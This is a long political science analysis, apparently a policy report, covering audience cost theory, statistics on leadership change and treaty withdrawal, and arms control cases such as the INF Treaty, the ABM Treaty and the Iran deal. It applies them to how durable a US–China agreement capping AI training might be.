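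National honour mattered in these crises too, but it was at stake before anyone made a threat. In early April 1980, before Carter's ultimatum, 71 percent of Americans agreed that the hostage crisis was making their country look "weak and helpless".

Lastly, the governments that received these threats did not reason as audience cost theory expects. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned Nikita Khrushchev that missiles in Cuba would cause "a political explosion in the U.S.", and Khrushchev sent them anyway. Eden's accountability to the public made the British threat less believable to Nasser, who had planned to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war but dropped the idea after watching films of a huge anti-war rally in London.

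### Great powers and larger samples

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises "involving great powers, at least one of which was a democracy" that ended without war. They include the Eastern Crisis of 1878 between Britain and Russia, the Anglo-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898, and the Cuban missile crisis. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their own hands, that their opponents take little notice when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

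Statistical studies had seemed to favour the theory by showing that democracies do well in disputes. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, examined the data behind those studies and found that few cases contained a successful democratic threat, or a threat of any kind. They then examined more than 200 military threats from 1918 to 2001, each demanding that another state change its behaviour, and found that threats from democracies succeeded no more often than threats from other states.

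This is a problem for the idea that democracies are especially credible, but a smaller one for audience cost theory in general. A democracy that knew its threats were credible might make bigger demands, and so succeed no more often than other states. Gartzke and Lupu also point out in *Still Looking for Audience Costs* that autocrats may be able to create audience costs too, in which case the mechanism could exist without giving democracies an advantage.

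### A penalty that nobody pays

Defenders of the theory have a more general reply, which the political scientist Kenneth Schultz set out in 2001. He argued that larger penalties would be seen less often because leaders would take care to avoid them.

Suppose 100 leaders have made public threats and now regret them. Backing down would benefit 60 of them by 5 points each and the other 40 by 15 points each, before counting the audience cost, which is the penalty they would face at home. If that cost is 12 points, only the 40 back down, and they are punished for it. If it is 20, nobody backs down, and if it is zero, all 100 back down without punishment. A historian looking for punished leaders would find none in either of the last two cases, so he couldn't distinguish a very strong audience from an indifferent one by counting punishments.

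Slantchev uses this reasoning against Trachtenberg. If leaders work to avoid clear commitments because they don't want the public to constrain them, they must believe that breaking one would hurt them. And if such commitments do constrain leaders, it would be odd for their opponents never to notice. Slantchev also finds that leaders were punished in Trachtenberg's own cases. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany's foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government was heavily punished at home when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat.

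This reply is only partly convincing, because leaders have other reasons to be vague. Slantchev accepts that a clear threat may provoke the opponent or bring in other countries, and Snyder and Borghard think leaders avoid empty threats mainly because such threats are bad policy. Snyder and Borghard also object that a threat signals nothing unless it exposes the leader to some risk, and that some leaders do fail to follow through, so we can see what happens to them.

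Those failures are most informative when the leader did not foresee them. Eden knew that Washington opposed the use of force, but he presumably did not expect it to threaten the pound, or he would not have issued the ultimatum. He therefore had not taken this retreat into account when he issued it, and backing down still did him little harm.

Private records can also help distinguish a cost that leaders avoided from one that never existed. Kennedy told his advisers that he regretted his September warning, because doing nothing after such a statement would increase the risks. A week later he agreed with his brother Robert that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. Snyder and Borghard accept that Kennedy's fear was partly of audience costs, but regard these as secondary because a hawkish public had pushed him into giving the warning in the first place. Such records are rare, and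 Gartzke and Lupu doubt we should expect more. A leader using public anger as leverage would be unwise to write that down, and might be acting on instinct without ever putting it into words.

If audience costs are real, they should be larger where voters are likely to find out about a broken threat than where they are not. Potter and Baum studied military disputes over 35 years and found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only in countries with both a widespread, effective press and a robust opposition. Where either is missing, leaders can drop their threats with little fear of punishment.

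*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* addresses selection directly. It uses a model in which governments anticipate audience costs to estimate how large each country's costs would have to be to produce the disputes that occurred. Countries with larger costs start more disputes, because their opponents expect them to stand firm, but they also face fewer challenges from others. A free press and the rules for removing a leader help explain the differences in audience costs between countries. The method can estimate costs that no government incurred, but only by assuming that governments foresee them, which is disputed in the case studies.

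Experiments such as Tomz's avoid this problem, but historical research has not solved it. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser (2026) complain that both sides of the debate about nuclear threats still make too little allowance for it.

### Who can punish an autocrat?

The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that a leader can face audience costs without answering to voters. Senior officials can impose these costs if they can act together against the leader, if they think an empty threat is worse than no threat, and if foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable.

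Ministers struggle to act together against a dictator. Anyone who moves alone may end up in prison, so each waits until the others seem ready. Whether they can learn who is ready depends largely on who controls the secret police and senior appointments. Stalin controlled the secret police and could have officials arrested or killed. Khrushchev did not, and in 1964 his colleagues removed him after making sure the KGB was on their side. In Weeks's statistics, democracies were no better at signalling resolve than most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions included regimes built around one person, some monarchies and unstable governments whose politics outsiders could not understand.

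Slantchev notes in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences* that autocrats tend to face more severe penalties after losing power, which can make up for their lower chance of losing it. In a hypothetical example, a democratic leader with a 30 percent chance of losing an office worth 10 has the same expected loss as an autocrat with a 3 percent chance of losing 100.

Under Weeks's conditions, Xi Jinping seems unlikely to face high audience costs for breaking a promise. Xi abolished China's presidential term limit in 2018 and has repeatedly purged senior officials and generals. Weeks treats such purges as a sign, visible from abroad, that a leader faces little constraint.

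The Chinese public is a possible second audience. Jessica Chen Weiss has studied how the government handles nationalist protests, which can turn against the regime and are dangerous to suppress. It allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and prevented them in 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter. By allowing protests, the government showed that conceding would be politically risky, and by preventing them it showed that it was willing to compromise. In survey experiments that Weiss and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat of force. But they approved of vague tough talk, even when the government didn't act on it.

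All of this evidence concerns standing up to foreigners. For an AI agreement to create audience costs in China, citizens would have to hear about a breach from government-controlled media and be angry that their government had shown too little restraint towards foreigners. Neither seems likely. If Beijing faced consequences for breaking a cap on AI training, they would more probably come from other governments or from within the party leadership.

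### From threats to agreements

Snyder and Borghard looked only at threats made during a crisis and took no position on promises. But every coercive threat contains a promise, because the target must believe it will be left alone if it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro note in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that researchers have only recently begun to give these assurances proper attention.

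To settle the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He accepted publicity for the first promise because it would not trouble his allies, but he insisted on hiding the second because it might have made him look like an unreliable protector. Governments may want to keep concessions on military AI secret for the same reason, but they would then lose whatever protection an audience gives against those concessions being abandoned.

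Vagueness should be easier to avoid in an agreement than in a threat, because the other side helps write an agreement and can refuse to sign until the loopholes are gone. This works only if the other side doesn't want the loopholes too, and the vague wording of many AI declarations suggests that it often wants them.

If audiences care mostly about substance, a government's argument for an agreement may protect the agreement better than the pledge itself. Slantchev describes a version of audience costs in which leaders persuade the public during a crisis that a firm policy is necessary, and the public then punishes them for acting against that belief. The Sino-Indian War of 1962 may be an example. Slantchev argues that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, could no longer compromise once the opposition had forced him to publish his letters to China about the disputed border. Snyder and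 Borghard reply that Nehru was a hardliner throughout, and that public interest had faded by the time he ordered troops forward. On either account, Indians were angry mainly about China's conduct on the border rather than Nehru's consistency.

That is a policy effect, and it helps protect inherited commitments. Voters will object to a new president who permits very large training runs, regardless of who signed the cap, but only while they are convinced that such runs are dangerous.

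A rival also has to understand the politics that are supposed to reassure it. Mao Zedong seems to have mistaken criticism of China in the Indian press for Indian government policy. Beijing might similarly misjudge how American voters would react to a broken AI agreement, which even Americans find hard to predict. It could more easily see whether the opposition party supported the agreement. Schultz argues that a democracy's threats are most believable when the opposition backs them. The same should be true of its promises, since the opposition may be in power after the next election and have to keep them.

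## Statistics on leadership change and treaty exit

Political scientists have compiled records of thousands of leaders, alliances and treaties. These records give a better idea of what usually happens to a commitment when the leader who made it loses power than the few dramatic cases that historians of crises study.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied which alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001 a government ended before their scheduled end date. A non-democracy's alliances were more likely to end early when it came under a leader with a different supporting coalition, but such a change had no effect in democracies. If AI agreements behaved like these alliances, an American election would threaten them less than the history of the Paris Agreement suggests.

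### What counts as a new coalition

To find changes of coalition, researchers list a country's leaders and the dates they took over, then identify each leader's supporting coalition. They record a change when it differs from the predecessor's. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) introduced CHISOLS, the main dataset of this kind. It covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries, according to McCaig's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). The annual count in QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year* leaves out minor changes and coalitions that held power for 30 days or less.

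The alliance study measures only whether governments end alliances early. It therefore doesn't capture a government that lets an alliance lapse on its end date, or one that stays in but would never fight for its ally. By the same measure, a new government's refusal to renew Finke's five-year cap would not count as breaking a commitment.

In *Book Talk* (2023), an interview about her later work with Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes says democracies are steadier partly because successive leaders tend to share supporters, since each needs so many. If two successive leaders each need groups that make up 60 percent of the population, at least 20 percent of the population must belong to both coalitions, which is a third of each leader's supporters. Two dictators who each need only 5 percent may have no supporters in common.

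The other reason is that legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a leader who wants to change course. South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, but a court ruled that leaving required parliament's approval, and the country stayed.

Neither reason is entirely reassuring about the United States. An American president needs only about half the vote, so two winning coalitions need not overlap. The overlap depends on how many voters are willing to switch parties. Mattes worries that polarisation removes the pull towards the centre and leads governments to undo policies just because the other side adopted them. The alliance data end in 2001, before much of that polarisation. American courts have also been less willing than South Africa's to stop a government from leaving an agreement.

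### Democracies are less steady on trade

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) extended the comparison to four areas by testing whether a new coalition made a country more likely to abandon an alliance, change how it voted in the UN General Assembly, end economic sanctions, or import more or less from a given partner. Democracies were steadier than non-democracies in the first three areas. In trade, a new coalition made policy more likely to change in both democracies and non-democracies.

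The UN result is relevant to AI declarations because a UN vote has no legal force, and a president can change it by instructing the country's ambassador. If democracies are steady even in these votes, legal obstacles can't fully explain their steadiness. Shared supporters may contribute, but so may indifference, since few voters care how their country votes at the UN. Indifference might also protect a declaration on AI until AI becomes an election issue.

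The trade result seems to contradict an earlier paper, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States* (McGillivray and Smith, 2004), which found that trade stayed fairly constant when a democracy changed its leader but fell when an autocracy did.

Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. McGillivray and Smith looked at changes of leader, many of which leave the same party in power. If four of ten handovers in democracies brought in a new coalition and cut imports from some partner by 10 percent, and the other six left imports unchanged, the average fall would be only 4 percent, which normal variation in trade could easily hide.

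The results also depend on whether a study looks for a decline in trade or for change in either direction. If two of the four new coalitions cut imports by 10 percent and the other two raised them by 10 percent, the average change would be zero, and only the second kind of study would detect that policy had shifted in all four. The later study's data also run to 2018, so they include more recent trade conflicts.

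On this reading, a new president from the same party poses little risk to an AI agreement. The risk comes when a new coalition takes power, and it is larger if the agreement affects people's livelihoods, as trade does.

Leadership change can also cause disputes between countries that remain in an agreement. Rosendorff and Smith (2015), in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*, found that a change of leader in either of two countries made a formal complaint between them at the World Trade Organization more likely, and that turnover in autocracies raised the risk greatly. A complaint is better than withdrawal, but it requires a body to hear it, which most AI commitments so far lack.

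### How often states leave treaties

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty about once every ten days. But the withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements. States had left only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945.

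Many of these exits were harmless. A foreign ministry may clear out treaties that no longer do anything, or a state may leave an old agreement because it has joined the new version. Averell Schmidt separated these from cases in which one state walked out while the others remained bound. Of 1,430 withdrawals between 1945 and 2010, only 572 were of this second kind. They affected 222 of the 2,579 treaties in the data, and they were much rarer in security than elsewhere:

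| Subject of treaty | Treaties | First exits by a single state | Exits per 100 treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 244 | 9 | 4 |
| Environment | 454 | 39 | 9 |
| Economics | 1,049 | 121 | 12 |
| Human rights, including labour | 396 | 77 | 19 |

Some treaties appear in more than one row. The figure for security may be low partly because security agreements are less likely than others to contain an exit clause.

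In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen found a similar pattern in more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. Even allowing for how many treaties each state had joined, those most prone to leaving included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are among the most committed to international cooperation. Some of their exits were principled. For example, countries with strong women's rights were more likely to leave old labour conventions that barred women from certain jobs, supposedly to protect them. A state's total number of exits is therefore a poor guide to whether it would keep an AI agreement.

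Bang-Jensen also found that states were more likely to leave treaties with precise rules and treaties that delegated authority to an outside body. This is a difficulty for an AI agreement, because a cap on training needs an exact threshold and probably inspectors. Precision should make a breach easier to detect and punish, but it also lets a government see exactly what it would gain by leaving. Procedures for settling disputes may reduce the risk of exit, which is another reason to include them in an AI agreement.

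### What a state pays for leaving

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* estimates how other countries respond when a state leaves a treaty, by counting how many treaties they later ratify that the leaving state already belonged to. Comparing only the years before and after an exit would be misleading, because all countries might be ratifying less by then. Schmidt therefore uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change among members of the abandoned treaty with the change among similar countries outside it.

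In Schmidt's simplified example, members ratify an average of 1.5 treaties with the leaving state before the exit and 0.5 afterwards, a drop of 1. The average for non-members falls from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference between the two drops, or 0.5 fewer treaties.

In the seven years after a state announced its exit from a treaty, the treaty's members ratified an estimated 7.9 percent fewer treaties with that state than they otherwise would have. The estimates ranged from 5.3 percent after one year to 9.8 percent after four. Non-members showed no significant change. A typical treaty had about 25 members, which together made about 339 ratifications over the seven years instead of about 368, or roughly one fewer per member.

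States faced this penalty even for leaving lawfully, since all but two of the 222 first exits followed the treaty's notice rules. But the penalty is small, and a government that expected to gain a decisive lead in AI would hardly stay in an agreement to avoid losing 29 ratifications. That figure is an average, and the penalty was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty had created an international organisation.

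Exits from all kinds of treaty reduced later cooperation on related subjects. Exits from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, probably because such exits do more direct harm to the other members. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a weaker effect on other subjects, and some of that decline seems to have begun before the exit. When Schmidt excluded treaties that covered several subjects, the effects of exit on other subjects were weaker.

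There are several reasons not to apply the 7.9 percent directly to AI:

- The data include only nine first exits from security treaties.
- Treaties with fewer than 19 members showed no clear penalty, and the study excluded agreements between two states. The first serious AI agreement might have only a handful of members.
- The effect was weak in the 1960s and 1970s and most consistent after the Cold War, so it may depend on how the great powers are getting along.
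- A state that stops complying without announcing its exit does not appear in the data at all.

Ratification counts are also an indirect measure of how countries punish a state that leaves a treaty. Refusing to ratify a fisheries convention is an odd way to punish one of its members, because the refusing country also loses the other members' cooperation. Countries may punish the state more directly through tariffs or by withholding intelligence, which ratification counts would miss.

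### The bill goes to the successor

Schmidt ran two further tests closely related to changes of leader. The first showed no sign that leaving a treaty made a leader more likely to lose office over the next six years. Voters or party colleagues may still have disapproved, and leaders who expected to lose office if they left may have decided against leaving.

The second test compared countries that changed leader after an exit with countries that did not. Other treaty members penalized both groups about equally, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that partners punish the leader and forgive the country. Some evidence does support that theory. McGillivray and Smith found that a change of leader in autocracies restored trade between countries whose relations had deteriorated. The French case is also consistent with the theory. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France after President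 Charles de Gaulle pulled out of the agreement on allied forces in 1966, but their treaty-making with France had returned to normal by 1972, two years after his death.

One explanation is that partners have no reason to forgive a new leader who stays outside the treaty. Another is that Schmidt counted every change of leader, including those that left the same coalition in power. Whatever the reason, a president who abandons an AI agreement may leave most of the penalty to later presidents. That makes the penalty a weak deterrent for a leader who cares mainly about the next election.

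### When a member leaves an organisation

An AI agreement might create an organisation to inspect data centres and revise technical limits. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. It counts an organisation as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or closed its headquarters.

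Their earlier research found that states tend to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when others have already left. Having a nationalist government did not predict withdrawal between 1975 and 2014. A new supporting coalition can shift a country's preferences.

Most organisations survived a member's exit. On average, a withdrawal did not clearly raise the risk that an organisation would cease to exist, and neither did several withdrawals at once, though the estimates for group exits were very uncertain. In 40 percent of cases, the state later rejoined. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. All 12 survived, and it rejoined six.

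Founders were one of two kinds of member whose exit seemed to matter more. After a founder left, an organisation's estimated risk of death was about five times as high. But only about 0.7 percent of organisations died in an average year, so across the 74 withdrawals by founders in the data, an effect of that size corresponds to only two or three deaths. Some of those organisations may already have been failing, in which case the founder's exit was a result of the decline.

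Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report that organisations were more likely to survive when an economically powerful member left. They suggest that such an exit can prompt reforms or bring the remaining members together. When the United States left the UN's industrial development organisation in the 1990s, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff, Britain and Germany decided to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra money.

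The statistical evidence for this is much weaker than it looks. The model estimates that a powerful member's exit cuts an organisation's risk of death in the following year to practically zero, probably only because no organisation in the data died in the year after such an exit. The data contain 100 of these exits. At a death rate of 0.7 percent, there would be about an even chance of no deaths among them even if the exits had no effect. The result is good evidence against rapid collapse, but it does not show that losing a powerful member helps.

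Survival is also a weak measure of whether an organisation is effective, because it can keep its headquarters and annual meeting while doing almost nothing. An AI inspectorate might survive in this way even if it could no longer enter American data centres.

The closest parallel to a training cap may be the organisations that tried to control the supply of a commodity. Australia, which produced 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced in 1991 that it was leaving the producers' association. The association then ran short of money and influence and eventually dissolved. The International Tin Council restricted supply to support prices, but producers outside it kept selling, and it ended in 1990. A cap on AI training also restrains only its members, and a large member that leaves can undo much of what the others achieve.

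### Why low exit rates prove little

States choose which treaties to join, and they tend to choose ones they already expect to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this objection in 1996 to studies that treated good compliance as a sign that treaties work. Suppose 100 governments are considering a limit on AI, and 80 of them would observe it even without an agreement:

| Agreement | Join | Later leave | Governments it restrains |
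|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Treaty with a strong penalty | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Treaty with a weak penalty | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The treaty with a weak penalty does more good than the voluntary pledge, which changes nothing. But the treaty loses a tenth of its members and the pledge loses none, so the pledge would rank higher on exit rates alone.

There is direct evidence that governments choose this way. Chiba and colleagues found that democracies limit what they promise their allies. In *No False Promises*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2017) found that the American officials they surveyed were reluctant to join an agreement their country might later break.

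Studies of new coalitions partly avoid the problem, because a government that inherits an alliance did not choose it. This makes the 2009 alliance study better evidence of durability than any count of exits. But the earlier government may have considered its opponents when it chose the alliance. An American treaty usually needs votes from both parties to pass the Senate, so the treaties the next government would most dislike seldom take effect. Democratic alliances may last mainly because of this early screening, rather than because anything stops a new government from leaving. An AI agreement that a president made alone, against the opposition's wishes, would not have gone through this screening and might not be as durable.

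Selection also affects the estimated penalty for leaving. Schmidt's data include only states that decided leaving was worth it. Others may have stayed because they expected a heavier penalty, so the average penalty for leaving across all states could be higher than 7.9 percent.

### Is an AI agreement more like an alliance or like trade?

Mattes and Leeds chose their four policy areas to differ in how sharply the issue divides society, how much the leader alone controls it, and whether international law binds the country. AI commitments also differ in all three ways.

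The US–Chinese understanding that humans should control nuclear weapons is closer to an alliance, at least on the first point, because hardly any American voter or company loses money from it. The alliance evidence suggests that a new coalition in Washington would keep such a promise, and that the greater risk would come from a new coalition in a non-democratic partner. Xi Jinping has led China since 2012, so its side of the understanding has not yet been through a change of leader. A successor from the Communist Party might rely on much the same groups as Xi, or might come to power by defeating them.

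A cap on training compute looks more like trade. It imposes large costs on labs, chipmakers and the places that host data centres, while helping rivals, testing companies and perhaps workers whose jobs AI threatens. If these groups support different parties, we should expect, from the trade evidence, that policy will shift when the governing coalition changes, in democracies as well as autocracies.

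Joe Biden's trade policy was an exception to that prediction. He kept much of Donald Trump's policy, which Mattes attributes partly to both men competing for blue-collar workers. An AI agreement might survive an election in the same way if both parties need the support of the people who benefit from it.

The same evidence complicates the proposal to enforce an AI agreement through trade, because the agreement would then depend on the area in which democracies' policies are least stable. A new government in a member state might want to keep the AI limits but refuse to impose the tariffs that enforce them, since the tariffs would hurt its own exporters.

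The comparison with alliances is more hopeful but limited, because allies usually face a common enemy, which gives a new government a reason to keep the pact it inherits. By contrast, in an AI agreement between the United States and China, a new government in either country could win support by arguing that the other side benefits more.

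## Arms control agreements that were abandoned and that lasted

The parties to an arms control agreement are often each other's enemies, which makes arms control a closer match than alliances for a limit on AI between the United States and China. In each of these seven cases, at least one party broke the rules, left, or let the agreement lapse:

| Agreement | Legal form | Inspections | Who abandoned it | New governing coalition there? |
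|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Treaty | Yes | North Korea left in 2003 | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Treaty | None, only satellites | US left in 2002 | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Treaty | None | Soviet Union cheated from the 1970s | No |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Treaty | Until 2001 | Russia cheated, then the US left in 2019 | Russia no, US yes |
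| Landmine ban, 1997 | Treaty | None in practice | Five states bordering Russia left in 2025–26 | In some, but most parties agreed |
| New START, 2010 | Treaty | Until 2020 | Russia suspended it in 2023, and the US let it lapse in 2026 | Russia no, US yes |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Political commitment | Yes | US left in 2018 | Yes |

All four American departures came under a president who had replaced one from the other party. The Soviet Union, Russia and North Korea abandoned commitments without such a change. This is roughly the reverse of the alliance statistics, in which new coalitions disrupted the commitments of non-democracies but not those of democracies. Seven troubled agreements are too few to overturn that pattern, but they are a reason to doubt that it holds between rivals.

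### Cheating in secret

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and within about two years had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

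American officials had voiced suspicions since 1980 but could not prove them. The expected penalty is $d \times A$ in the earlier notation, so with detection this unlikely, the size of the audience cost hardly mattered. The programme continued under all three Soviet leaders who succeeded Leonid Brezhnev. It employed tens of thousands of people, which created a kind of coalition lock-in that protected the cheating.

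The Soviet Union could have left the convention by giving three months' notice. Finke notes that no state has ever left, which makes the convention look perfectly durable if one counts only exits. A secret AI project might employ far fewer people than Biopreparat and so produce fewer defectors, but it would need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than a fermenter.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched, but the treaty provided for inspections only until 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia denied the accusation,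 and the United States stayed in the treaty for another five years.

Russian officials had complained for years that China and other neighbours could build missiles that the treaty denied to Russia. Russia could have left with six months' notice, but cheating was more attractive because Russia got its missile while the United States still had none. When Donald Trump withdrew in August 2019, Russia could also blame Washington for ending the treaty.

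Russia faced few consequences for the violation. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies, and NATO's members declared in December 2018 that Russia was in violation. But Russia's relations with the West had already collapsed after it seized Crimea in 2014, so it had little goodwill left to lose. An AI agreement between rivals could have the same weakness, since a country that already distrusts its partner has less trust to withdraw if the partner breaks the agreement.

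### Inspectors can catch a cheat but not keep a member

Unlike the Soviet Union, North Korea could not cheat quietly. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all but five of its members from having nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the others use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea responded in March 1993 by giving three months' notice that it would leave the treaty.

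In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze plutonium production, so North Korea gained from threatening to leave. That arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. In January 2003 North Korea left the NPT, arguing that it had to give only one more day's notice because it had given the rest in 1993.

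After inspections exposed its cheating, North Korea chose to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty openly. Finke reports that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and that the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. The sanctions since then have been severe, but the ruling family has kept its power and its weapons.

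The Iran deal is harder to reconcile with the hope that better verification will hold an agreement together. In 2015, Iran agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in bombs, and it shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. In return, the Security Council suspended its sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 anyway, objecting that the limits would expire too soon and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

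Few American companies had a reason to defend the Iran nuclear deal, because the United States had kept most of its own trade embargo. Boeing was the main exception, with agreements to sell Iranian airlines about $20 billion of aircraft at list prices. When the Treasury said it would revoke the licences, Boeing gave up the sales without a public fight. It was a large supplier to the American government, and presumably had more to lose from a quarrel with the president than from losing the Iranian orders.

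### What followed the exit from the Iran deal

Iran kept to the limits for a year after the United States left the deal. The other powers stayed, but their companies would not risk losing access to American banks, so Iran received little of the trade it had expected. It began to break the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

Joe Biden wanted to rejoin the Iran nuclear deal. Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, and Biden could not give one. In McGillivray and Smith's theory, partners forgive a country once it has replaced the leader who cheated. Iran had good reason not to forgive the United States, because voters could elect Trump again, as they did in 2024.

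Under the deal, any participant could bring back UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. When the United States tried to do this in 2020, nearly all the council's members replied that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany brought the sanctions back in 2025. An AI agreement could likewise include a penalty that no great power can veto and a rule that a country loses the right to trigger the penalty if it leaves.

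Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again on February 28, 2026, and no treaty followed. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran gave themselves 60 days in a June 18 memorandum to negotiate a final agreement but missed the deadline. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while Washington would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. A later president could withdraw a waiver in a day, but Iran would need time to re-enrich the diluted uranium.

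In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection duties, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in November.

The 2018 exit was not the only cause of all this. Some of the deal's limits would have begun to expire by now anyway, and Israel had opposed the deal from the beginning. But before the exit, inspectors could say how much enriched uranium Iran had and where it was, and in late 2026 they could not.

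### Did American voters punish anyone?

The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a good place to look for an audience cost because it was public, lawful and decided by one president. The treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither superpower would attack first if it could not protect itself from retaliation. President Clinton had supported the treaty's principles and tried to convince Russia that American missile defences would stay small. President George W. Bush wanted to go beyond the treaty's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Missile Defense* (2002). In December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the treaty stopped the government from protecting Americans against terrorists and "rogue states".

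Senior Democrats condemned Bush's decision to leave the ABM Treaty. Time's *Bush Drops a Bomb on the ABM Treaty* reported that Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, predicted an arms race. But the Carnegie Endowment (2002), a foreign policy institute, noted that Senate Democrats had already dropped a bill that would have cut $1 billion from missile defence and prevented tests that broke the treaty. They wanted to show unity after the September 11 attacks. Bush's party gained seats in both houses of Congress in November 2002.

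Most voters had no policy reason to object. In July 2000, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup that the government should pay for a missile shield, and 36 percent said it should not. Moore reports in *Public Supports Concept of Missile Defense* that few had followed the issue closely and most did not know that the country had no such shield. People who think they already have a missile shield are unlikely to punish a president for leaving a treaty that restricts it.

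The foreign reaction was mild too. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Vladimir Putin called the decision "mistaken" but said it did not threaten Russia. The Carnegie Endowment attributed the mild reaction to few countries wanting to pick a fight with a power that had no equal, and to allies not wanting to criticise a president at war. The first reason is an example of the power shift problem.

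Russia renounced another treaty, START II, a day after the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect, but START II had never come into force, and weeks earlier the two countries had signed a new agreement to reduce their arsenals. The exit may have had a larger consequence later. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the exit for them. Russia might have built them in any case, but if the exit was the cause, the consequence came nine years after Bush left office.

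Leaving the Iran deal could have hurt a president more, because the public knew about it. In one poll taken days before the withdrawal, 63 percent of Americans wanted to stay in and 29 percent wanted to leave. In other polls that spring, more people disapproved of the deal than approved, so support was less firm than the first poll suggests. Trump's approval rating hardly moved after the withdrawal. Democrats won the House that November, but they campaigned mainly on health care.

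Congress had never given the deal much protection, and when Trump left it, he did what majorities in both houses had wanted in 2015. That year, the House voted against the deal, and 58 senators tried to bring a resolution against it to a vote, two short of the 60 they needed.

The INF exit produced even less reaction. For a year, Congress refused to fund the purchase or deployment of the missiles the treaty had banned, though it allowed research and testing. The treaty hardly came up in the 2020 presidential campaign.

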